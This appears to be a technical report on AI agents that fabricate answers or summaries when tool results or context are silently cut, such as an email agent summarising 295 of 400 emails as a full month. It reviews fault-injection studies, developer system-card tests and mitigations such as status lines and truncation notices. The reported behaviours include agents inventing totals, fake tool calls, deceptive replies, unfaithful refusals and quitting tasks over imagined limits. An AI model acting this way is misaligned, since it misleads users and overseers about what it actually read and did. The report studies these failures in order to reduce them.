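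Indifference explains why the inventions fit the request so neatly, which confabulation does not. If training rewards replies that look right to a grader, the model will produce quotations of the right length on the right subject, whether or not it has any representation of the truth. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in a written exam. But agents that honestly report an outright refusal don't seem completely indifferent, so the description fits some situations better than others.

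When text is cut without any signal to the model, "lying" seems the wrong word. "Confabulation" describes what happens in the single reply, and "indifference" describes how training could have made such replies common, so both can be right. When the cut is signalled, lying becomes a serious possibility, particularly if the model's hidden reasoning mentions the missing emails and its reply doesn't. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the model lied. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately, and the final text alone often isn't enough to do so.

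The fix depends on whether the model had any sign that text was missing. If it had none, the harness should supply one. If it had a clear notice and ignored or concealed it, another notice may do little, and the operator needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's account.

### What the developers' standards ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic says it holds Claude to "high standards of honesty". Those standards allow what Anthropic calls performative assertions. thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives the examples of playing devil's advocate and speaking as a character. An email summary doesn't qualify, because the user takes it as a sincere account of the emails. An agent that knows it has read only 295 of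 400 emails, but presents its summary as covering them all, therefore falls short of those standards.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduce a set of tests for compliance with the Spec and list honesty and factuality as separate subjects. The separation is useful here because fabricating a summary of text that was silently cut is a failure of factuality, even if it isn't dishonest.

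According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI also ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without assigning them numbers. By that ranking, "I did not receive this email" is better than an invented delivery date, whereas a benchmark that counts only correct answers gives both zero. OpenAI presents the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly, so neither company's standard guarantees that an agent will say what it hasn't read.

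## How often agents guess, and what changes the rate

Two studies from 2026 made agents' tools fail on purpose, a method called fault injection, to measure how often the agents guess. The researchers chose what each tool returned, so they could compare every reply with what the agent had received. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* asked for single values, such as a bank balance. Kaynar and colleagues set longer tasks that involved files, databases and web requests. The studies counted different things and reached opposite results on truncation, although their overall rates look similar, at 14.10% and 17.3%.

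### When a single value is missing

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* used 1,024 test items from 16 fictional company systems, including banking, staff records and medical results. Each item asks for one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The account is invented, so the model can't know the balance from its training. The test forces the model to call the tool, which returns something unusable every time, so the only accurate reply is that the value isn't available.

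The tool fails in eight ways. A server error or a timeout returns the status "error". The other six failures return the status "ok" but no usable value. The study calls these six unsignalled, but they are not all silent in this report's sense, because a balance replaced by the word REDACTED is a fairly strong clue that something went wrong.

The model under test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted its replies into four groups. Suppose the tool returns the garbled balance "#Zx!!":

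- An honest report explains that the service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances, when the tool exists to look them up.
- A hedged answer gives a balance and warns that it may be wrong.
- A fabrication gives a balance with no warning, whether the model invented it ("$4,182.30") or copied the garbled text.

In this study, "dishonest" means a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal (declining for a false reason), regardless of intent. The 14.10% is the dishonest share of 688 items. It excludes the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds could be true. Fabrications alone came to 13.95%, so unfaithful refusals added only one reply. Only one in 5,111 replies across the study was hedged, so users can't count on a warning.

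The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. Each figure below is the share of 86 replies that were dishonest. The deployment prompt instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt omits that instruction. The last column uses the standard prompt from smolagents, a framework for building agents.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt | smolagents prompt |
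|---|---|---|---|
| The word REDACTED in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| A garbled value | 16.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Outdated or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| A record without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

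Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 replies to a signalled failure was dishonest. With that many replies, the true rate could still be nearly 2%, but it is clearly far below the rate for most unsignalled failures.

The overall rate of 14.10% is less informative because it depends on the researchers' decision to weight all eight failures equally. Leaving out the two signalled failures raises it to 18.8%. An agent whose tools mostly return clear errors would have a lower rate than 14.10%, and one whose tools mostly return damaged data would have a higher rate. The margin of error is also wide (8% to 21%), because items about the same company system resemble each other.

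The 45.3% also needs care because a reply that the balance is "REDACTED" counts as a fabrication, even though a user would notice the error at once. The rates for redacted and garbled values therefore overstate how often the model invented something believable.

The instruction to rely on the tool's output raised fabrication from 8.43% to 13.95%, though it was probably meant to keep the model close to its data. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, also fabricated more with it, by 6 to 17 percentage points. A more strongly worded version gave 12.06%, so stronger wording did not clearly increase fabrication further.

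Developers who use a ready-made framework inherit its prompt. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. CrewAI's prompt, which demands a final answer most firmly, produced a dishonest rate of 24.67%. The researchers tested it in a simpler, single-turn setup, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Requiring the model to write a status line before its answer greatly reduced the rate, as the next section explains.

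### When partial data looks complete

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. Each task had a known correct answer that could be reached another way if one tool failed. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, including refused access, timeouts and truncated results. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the correct answer in 45.6%, honestly reported failure in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%.

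Fabrication here means a final answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value. In one run, an agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. A truncated read had returned half of the rows. $32,000 was the correct sum for those rows, but the agent had no basis for claiming that it covered every row.

Partial data produced the most fabrication in every agent, with a combined rate of 38.3%. The next highest rate was 16.4%, for garbled output, and the lowest was 6.1%, for a locked database.

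The 38.3% figure may understate the effect of partial data. The researchers assigned this fault to 324 runs, but it was applied in only 307, and in 84 of those it left the data unchanged, for instance because a query had returned just one row. The agent therefore received degraded data in 223 runs. If all 124 fabrications came from those runs, the rate would be 56%, but some were probably ordinary mistakes, so the real figure is likely lower.

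For responses from the web server, the fault apparently changed the numbers instead of truncating the data, which would be even harder for an agent to notice.

#### Changing only the returned content

Different faults affected different tools, so comparing the faults doesn't show that the content of a tool's response caused the fabrication. To test that, Kaynar and colleagues took 27 tasks, made the same tool fail at the same point, and varied only what it returned.

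| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated less than half as often after a denial as after receiving partial data. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from more correct answers. This is probably because every task could be completed another way, and a denial prompted the agent to look for it. Similarly, an email agent that learned 105 emails were missing might fetch them instead of only reporting the gap.

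The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial, so a clear denial reduced fabrication only slightly.

#### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data.

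In the same study, when a call kept failing visibly, agents that retried it at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. These results count against another possible explanation, that agents make something up because repeated attempts have left them short of steps.

The direct evidence for silent ingestion is weaker. After receiving partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. But an agent that noticed the problem and switched to another source wouldn't have repeated the call either. The comparison of returned content is better evidence, because agents did worse when the data looked less suspicious.

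### Why the studies disagree about truncation

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, truncation was the least harmful of the six unsignalled failures under the deployment prompt, at 3.5%. Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data was the most harmful fault, at 38.3%. The results probably differ mainly because of what was left after the cut.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the tool's response was cut off before the requested value. A model asked for a balance received a record without one, so it could detect the gap by comparing the record with the question. In the revenue task, the truncated response still contained rows the agent could add up. The request didn't say how many rows there should be, so the agent couldn't tell from it that the total covered only half of them.

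The ranking in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* is also less reliable than it looks. The 3.5% is three replies out of 86. There were seven under the neutral prompt and nine under the smolagents prompt, and truncation was only the fourth most harmful of the six failures under either prompt. All three rates are still far below 38.3%. Different models and a broader definition of fabrication may explain some of the remaining gap.

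The studies also differ on signalled failures. Kaynar and colleagues recorded fabrication in 15.3% of runs with refused permission and 14.7% of runs with a timeout, while *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found almost none. Task design is a plausible reason, because an agent with a second route can receive a clear error, try something else and still end up with a wrong answer. A clear error helps, but it doesn't guarantee an honest result at the end of a long task.

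#### Which case an overflowing inbox resembles

If the harness silently drops the oldest 105 of 400 emails, the other 295 still look like a plausible month of email. This makes the case more like the revenue task than the missing balance, though that is an inference, because neither fault-injection study tested summaries of long documents or mailboxes.

The match is closest for questions that require a total. If a user asks how much suppliers invoiced this month, an agent can correctly add up the invoices in the 295 emails it read and present the sum as the month's total. "Summarise this month's email" matches less closely, because a summary can leave out a quarter of the mailbox without containing any wrong figure.

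Some questions about the same mailbox are more like the missing balance. If the harness cuts the supplier's email halfway through, before it gives the proposed delivery date, and the user asks for that date, the text the model receives clearly lacks it, so an honest reply is more likely. An operator who tests only with specific questions like this could get good results from an agent that fails at overviews.

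Both studies built a failure into every run counted above, so their rates apply only when something has gone wrong. To estimate the overall rate, an operator also needs to know how often text goes missing. If text is silently cut before 50 of an agent's 1,000 summaries, and 38.3% of those 50 contain a fabrication, then about 19 of the 1,000 do, or 1.9%. An agent that handles only large mailboxes could have a much higher overall rate with the same model, because its text would be cut more often.

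### Written reasoning and the choice of model

Many agents write out their reasoning before acting. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but the share of cases where agents admitted failure fell from 37.1% to 28.9%.

This suggests that the model in the New Mexico demonstration, which ran without reasoning, might have fabricated less with it. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time or tokens may also get more fabricated answers without seeing a drop in correct ones. Reasoning is only a partial remedy, since 38% is still a high rate.

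The four agents differed considerably:

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. About half of the runs in which Haiku didn't reach the correct answer ended in fabrication, compared with a third for Llama 3.1 8B and a sixth for DeepSeek-V4. A more capable agent can therefore fail less often, but its failures can be harder to detect.

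Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, and four models are too few to show that the choice of model matters little.

### Questions about content that isn't there

An agent may also be asked about an email that is missing altogether. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested a similar situation with 35 open-weight models, which organisations can download and run themselves. A program generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew what they contained. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered instead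 of saying the information was absent.

The test used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. That scale gives fairly precise rates for these questions, but it doesn't make the questions more typical of real work.

The table shows five of the models at three input lengths. Each figure is the lowest rate Roig obtained for that model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

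| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions. The rate varied widely by model, from 1.19% to 78.27%.

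Roig stresses that the lowest fabrication rate available rose from 1.19% to 3.19% and then to 10.25% as the input grew. The last increase compares different models, because GLM 4.5 wasn't among the eleven tested at 200,000 tokens. Comparing each model with itself is fairer. All eleven fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with increases ranging from less than one percentage point to 62.

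When a mailbox doesn't fit in the context window, a larger window lets the model receive more of the emails, but the longer input may also make it more likely to invent an answer about something that none of them contains. GLM 4.6 does well on short documents but would be a poor choice for a window filled to 200,000 tokens. An operator should test a model at the input length it will handle in use.

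A model's accuracy at finding facts did not predict how often it invented answers. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. When the documents contained no answer, Llama invented one 49.5% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 3.37%. A test limited to content the model has received would score these two models about the same.

Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution against fabrication, did not eliminate it. In 53% of the combinations of model, input length and hardware, a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate.

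Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and ran the experiments around the end of 2025. The experiments included no proprietary models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and no summarisation tasks.

### Developers' own tests with missing inputs

OpenAI and Anthropic have run tests in which the user refers to something the model never received. They published the results in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's testing.

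OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by answering as if the model had seen the missing chart. OpenAI's older reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

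The improvement followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete, including requests with important content removed and tools that were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The other results moved in the same direction:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
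| Browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, share of cases where the model rightly held back | 44% | 53% |

The largest gains are on the first three tests, which closely match the training situations. Scores on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details, rose by only nine points. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that a model can learn to admit one kind of gap without becoming equally good at recognising others. A mailbox that is three-quarters complete may not closely resemble any of the training cases.

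Anthropic's closest measure is input hallucination with missing context. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, this test uses 500 prompts with something left out. A prompt may name an attachment that isn't there, contain an unfilled template placeholder, or refer to an earlier conversation that never took place. An honest model should point out the missing material or ask for it.

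Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models compared, and shows the rates in a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, gives the chart's values as shares of replies without a hallucination: 93.8% for Mythos Preview and 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the next best. These second-hand figures correspond to hallucination rates of 6.2% and 19.2%, or about 31 and 96 of the 500 prompts.

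These rates also don't represent everyday use, because Anthropic selected prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate. That makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it would on ordinary requests, and it may do the same to closely related models. Part of the improvement could therefore come from how Anthropic chose the prompts.

A companion test with another 500 prompts asked models to run code, read files or query databases without giving them the tools to do so. Anthropic found that its earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result. An email agent could invent an entire mailbox this way. An operator can detect this by checking the harness's log for the call. Mythos Preview usually stated that it had no such tool, but according to *Honesty & Hallucinations* it still hallucinated on 15.2% of these prompts.

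In the missing-image and missing-attachment tests, the prompt refers to material that isn't there. A model can score well on these tests and still treat 295 emails as a whole month's worth, because nothing in that input shows that another 105 are missing.

All of these results also come from models that have since been surpassed. Neither fault-injection study tested the strongest current models; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, fast models from 2025. Goel reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, that Anthropic's range now includes Haiku 5.5 for lighter work and Opus 5.5 for most tasks, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 above them. Given the drop from o3 to GPT-5, current models probably admit obvious gaps more often than the models in these studies did. The drop is weaker evidence about partial data. Even DeepSeek-V4,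 the most reliable of the four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested, fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

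## Telling the model what is missing

A developer usually can't retrain the model but can change what it receives. The options, from strongest to weakest, are to reject text that doesn't fit, mark each place where text was cut, give the model an accepted way to report failure, and instruct it not to invent content. Each option relies more than the previous one on the model to detect missing text.

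### Rejecting input that does not fit

If the interface rejects an oversized request, the model can't write a false summary in response. Anthropic's interface does this for every model, returning a 400 error that reads "prompt is too long". But on Claude 4.5 and newer models, it accepts input that fits in the window but leaves too little room for the reply. The reply then stops when the window is full, and the response carries the stop reason `model_context_window_exceeded`. A harness that doesn't check for it could pass on a summary that ends at the 280th email as if it were finished.

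The harness receives the error and still has to do something useful with it. OpenAI's error message, quoted in *Responses API*, contains a request for the developer to adjust the input but no figures. A harness can supply figures by counting tokens before it sends anything. In the mailbox example, it could tell the user that the emails come to 240,000 tokens and only 177,000 will fit.

A tool can also refuse a request, and its error reaches the model directly. If an agent asks for all 400 emails, an email tool with a limit of 100 could return "400 emails match; request a shorter date range" instead of the newest 100. The best evidence for this design is the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues in which a denial led to less than half as much fabrication as partial data did. Every task there had a second route to the answer, so a refusal might not work as well when the agent has no other route.

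Errors also interrupt people's work, which is why some developers turn them off. ammario (2025), working on a coding agent, added code that turned on automatic truncation for every OpenAI request that didn't specify a truncation setting, so that long conversations could continue without overflow errors. That is defensible in a coding session, where old messages may matter little, but it is a bad choice for a summary, because the dropped items are what the user asked about. A harness can trim old conversation but return an error when the emails themselves don't fit.

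Even then, an overflow error can't reveal emails that the email tool never returned.

### Writing a notice at the cut

When trimming is unavoidable, code should insert a notice that says how much of the text is shown, how long the full text is and how to fetch the rest. The model can't write this notice itself because it receives only the shortened text.

Suppose the supplier's email quotes a long earlier thread and runs to 38,400 characters, and the harness limits each tool result to 10,000. A bad tool result looks like this, with angle brackets standing for the text of the email:

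```
status: ok
subject: Delivery schedule and quotation
body: <characters 1 to 10,000, ending with a complete sentence>
```

A good one looks like this:

```
status: PARTIAL
shown: characters 1 to 10,000 of 38,400 (26%)
to read more: call read_email with id=17 and start=10001
subject: Delivery schedule and quotation
body: <characters 1 to 10,000, ending with a complete sentence>
[CUT HERE. 28,400 characters of this email are not shown.]
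```

In the bad version, "ok" describes the tool call, but a model can easily think it describes the email. The good version has a status field that other code can read, which addresses tianpan.co's complaint that today's markers are only text. The good version also repeats the notice at the gap, because markers placed at gaps helped models find missing lines in *AbsenceBench*. Three more calls would fetch the rest of the email.

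Agents seem more likely to go back for missing text when the notice tells them how to get it. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents, in which the harness marked 518 of 56,164 tool results as cut. In 468 of these cases, the notice also suggested a way to recover the missing text, such as a narrower search. The agent's next step was a narrower request in 76.9% of those cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases where the notice gave no guidance. Only one agent gave up immediately after a notice with guidance.

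These figures come from observation, so differences between the harnesses or tasks may explain part of the gap. Kumar also could not tell whether the agents recovered the right content. The collection excluded runs that reached the step limit, so it would miss any agent that kept rereading shortened output until it ran out of steps.

The agent must also be able to follow the suggestion. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) saves long output to a file and adds a notice. If an agent can delegate work, the notice suggests handing the file to a helper agent. Helpers can't delegate, so their notice suggests searching the file in portions. Likewise, the notice above is useful only if `read_email` accepts a starting position.

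#### Where to make the cut

A badly placed cut can do damage that telling the model about it won't repair. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a computer's activity. Its tools returned JSON, a text format for structured data, and the harness cut long results at a fixed length. This happened to 3,827 of 11,189 results, and all of those became invalid JSON. The loss fell almost entirely on whatever came last, so in the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%.

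Sehgal and colleagues then replayed 864 recorded results through a different cutter that removed only whole rows, and none of them broke. An email harness can likewise cut between emails or paragraphs and put the date, sender and list of attachments first. A clean cut makes the notice more important, though, because there is no half-finished sentence to hint that text is missing.

Frameworks rarely do this for the developer. In a survey of seven frameworks, the same researchers found only one truncation function that both cut text by whole lines and reported the cut. LangChain's core library kept the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deleted the middle of anything over 20,000 characters.

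In one controlled experiment, badly cut tool results did not lower accuracy when the fault was conspicuous. The agent identified the cause in all 15 runs, but it made 28% more tool calls than with intact results because it had to find the evidence another way. But an agent summarising a supplier's email usually has no other source for the delivery date if that part is cut.

### Giving the model an accepted way to fail

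The next measure relies on the model to report the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested an instruction that requires the model to start its reply with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value, and the instruction lists examples such as an empty result or unreadable text.

Dishonest replies fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool's result but gave it no status to report. The rate was 4.51% when one of these replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool's output, and 6.54% when the other was added alongside it. According to the study, these worked less well because a model told only to verify still has no accepted alternative to answering.

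The same wording also helped when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks:

| Prompt | Dishonest replies without the status line | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| The study's deployment prompt | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| CrewAI (eight of the 16 company systems) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

The rates that remain in the frameworks are at least four times the headline figure of 0.87%, so developers should measure the effect with the prompt they use.

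A program can find the status line with a simple text search. Replies marked FAILED were honest reports 99.69% to 99.89% of the time. Replies without the line were fabrications 45.8% to 49.1% of the time, so a harness has good reason to hold them back.

Those reliability figures come from a test in which every tool result was unusable, so FAILED was always the right status. They show that the rest of the reply usually matched the label, but not how often a model would write FAILED above a usable result. The researchers also saw some replies with a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation.

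No one has tested whether the 0.87% figure holds for long summaries. The study's tasks called for single values, which a tool either returned or didn't. A summary based on 295 of 400 emails is neither OK nor FAILED. A summarising agent would need at least a third status, PARTIAL, or a separate status for each email, and neither option has been tested.

### Instructing the model not to invent

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. The effect depended on the fault:

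| Fault | Fabricated without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |

Correct answers hardly changed (45.6% without the instruction and 44.9% with it), so the instruction does little harm and is worth including. But it didn't help with partial data, where the rise from 38% to 40% is small enough to be chance. An agent that adds up half the rows in a table is using values that a tool returned, so it can follow the instruction exactly and still report a false total.

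Models also leave out information they have seen. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that omitted information a user needed because of the user's stored preferences. Without an added instruction, they did so silently in 18% to 54% of cases. A one-line instruction cut that to between 2% and 8%. It did much less to restore the missing information, and for one model it restored none, so its main effect was to make the models report the omission. They could report it because the information was in their context windows.

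### When code has to set the status

The status line has the same weakness as the honesty prompt. A model that has received 295 complete emails has no reason to write anything except OK. A status set by the model helps only when the failure can be detected from the model's input. When the remaining text looks complete, code has to set the status.

The code counts the emails that match the request and the emails in the final input. If the counts differ, it writes a note such as "PARTIAL: 295 of 400 emails, 8th to 30th of the month". This stops what Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. For example, a search that returns only 1,000 of 10,000 records does limited harm until an agent presents them as "the records".

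The notice also has to stay in the context after later trimming. If the harness attaches it to an early tool result and then drops that result to make room, the model loses both the emails and the warning. It is safer to trim first, count what is left, and then write the notice into the system prompt or the latest message. The harness should repeat this for every request because the emails in the window change during the session.

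*Fabrication After Tool Failure* proposes something similar as future work, turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. Its results suggest this would help, since dishonest replies almost disappeared when the tool returned an error. But an error gives the model no data to build an answer on, and Kaynar and colleagues also replaced the partial data with a denial instead of adding a warning to it. Neither study tested plausible partial data with a clear notice attached, which is what most email agents would receive.

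### Notices of how much window remains

Some models receive a running count of the space left in their context window. Anthropic calls this context awareness and introduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's documentation, the interface adds the size of the window to the system prompt and, after each tool call, a line reporting the tokens used so far, such as 35,000 out of 200,000. Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these notices, but newer models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, do not.

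For the newer models, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a replacement that is still in beta. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for all the work that follows one user message, and the model receives a countdown. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it, and it measures tokens used on the task rather than space left in the context window. Tool results count towards it, so with the 64,000 tokens in Anthropic's first example, an agent could read at most 106 of the 600-token emails without exceeding the budget. A tight budget could therefore lead an agent to leave emails unread, which is the kind of gap it was supposed to help manage.

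Neither kind of notice shows a model that text is missing. In the 720 runs that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the fullest prompt took up only 5.75% of the window, even though the harness cut a third of the tool results. A count of remaining space would have shown at least 94% free throughout. These notices can help an agent decide how many emails to fetch next, but only if it already has the total.

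They may also encourage a model to stop early. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the first model with this feature, when used in the company's coding agent, Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect the window to run out, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition had to put reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt. It also found that the model behaved normally when the company enabled a window of 1 million tokens but used only 200,000. Anthropic likewise warned that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears the limit, and published a sample prompt to counter this.

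But models can give up over imagined limits without any such notice. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models a puzzle that requires long sequences of moves and looked for failures in which the model claimed the task was too long for it. These made up 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Of the two, only Sonnet 4.5 has context awareness, so the feature is unlikely to be the whole cause of these failures. The study didn't compare the same model with and without notices, and solving a puzzle is very different from summarising a mailbox. The practical risk for a summarising agent is that it skims the last emails to save space, and an operator can look for that by checking whether later summaries are thinner than earlier ones.

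### False alarms and ignored notices

Measures that make a model more likely to report failure can also make it report failures that didn't happen. In the earlier example, text went missing before 50 of 1,000 summaries, and the agent fabricated in about 19 of them. If a new instruction made the agent wrongly refuse just 2% of the other 950, that would add 19 errors. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, two older models declined 10% of answerable questions. At that rate, the agent would wrongly refuse 95 summaries.

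A needless refusal usually does less harm than an invented delivery date, because the user can see it and try again. But users who see many needless refusals will start to ignore them. A status set by code avoids most of this problem because it appears only when the counts differ. It can still be wrong, for example if the mail server counts duplicates that the email tool removes.

Conversely, a model may receive a correct notice and carry on regardless. Of the next steps that Kumar examined after a bare marker, 56% were not narrower requests, though some of those agents may already have had what they needed. Sehgal and colleagues cite other research in which agents rarely used tools for recalling earlier output. They also cite *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study in which storing tool output in a file for retrieval made some models less accurate and left others unaffected.

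No wording guarantees that a model will act on a notice. The harness can print the same count directly above the summary, for example "Based on 295 of 400 emails", so the user sees it whatever the model writes.

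## Summarising more text than the window holds

The 105 emails that don't fit in the window are still in the mailbox, so instead of only reporting them as missing, the harness can give the model all 400 emails in parts that each fit.

### Working through the mailbox in batches

With a 200,000-token window, the procedure is as follows:

1. Code fetches the emails and counts them and their tokens before the model receives any text. It finds 400 emails and 240,000 tokens.
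2. The code reserves room for the instructions and the reply. That leaves 177,000 tokens, so it has to split the mailbox.
3. It makes ten batches of 40 emails, each 24,000 tokens long.
4. The model summarises each batch in a separate request. It writes a note of about 60 tokens (45 words) on every email, headed by the email's number, and copies dates, amounts and deadlines exactly.
5. After each request, the code records how much of each email the request contained. It also checks that the reply has 40 notes with the right numbers, and repeats the batch if any are missing.
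6. The model receives all 400 notes, 24,000 tokens in total, and merges them into the final summary.

The notes take up so little of the window that this works for up to 2,950 emails. Beyond that, the code has to split the notes as well.

Two batches of 200 emails would also fit, but ten smaller batches are better because models' summaries grow much less than the text they read. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured this with four open models in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*. When the input grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, and asking for a very detailed summary barely changed that. A 3,000-token summary of 200 emails would have an average of 15 tokens for each email.

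Even 40 emails per batch may be too many. Summaries averaged 2,087 tokens for a 16,000-token input and 1,391 for a 33,000-token input, which would be 76 and 25 tokens per email. A batch of 40 emails, at 24,000 tokens, falls between the two. A developer whose notes lack detail could try 20 emails per batch. Cim and colleagues prefer 4,000-token blocks because repeated summaries of the same text differed least at that length, but the mailbox would then take 60 requests. They measured free-form summaries, and asking for numbered notes may keep the output from shrinking as much.

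Each note keeps only a tenth of its email. Compaction keeps about as much (72 tokens per email at the rate in Anthropic's simulation), but here the model writes each note while the whole email is in the window, and the number shows which email to check the note against.

#### Keeping threads together

The supplier might propose a delivery date in one email and change it in another. If the two emails are in different batches, both notes can be correct and the summary can still give the old date. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this weakness in LangChain's version of the procedure, known as map-reduce: when a key fact spans two parts, the model never has all of it at once. The code should therefore group emails by thread before splitting them, instead of splitting strictly by date.

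Some threads are longer than a batch. Suppose 100 of the 400 emails belong to one dispute with a customer and come to 60,000 tokens. The code can split the thread between emails, with an overlap of two:

- part 1 contains emails 1 to 40 of the thread
- part 2 contains emails 39 to 78
- part 3 contains emails 77 to 100

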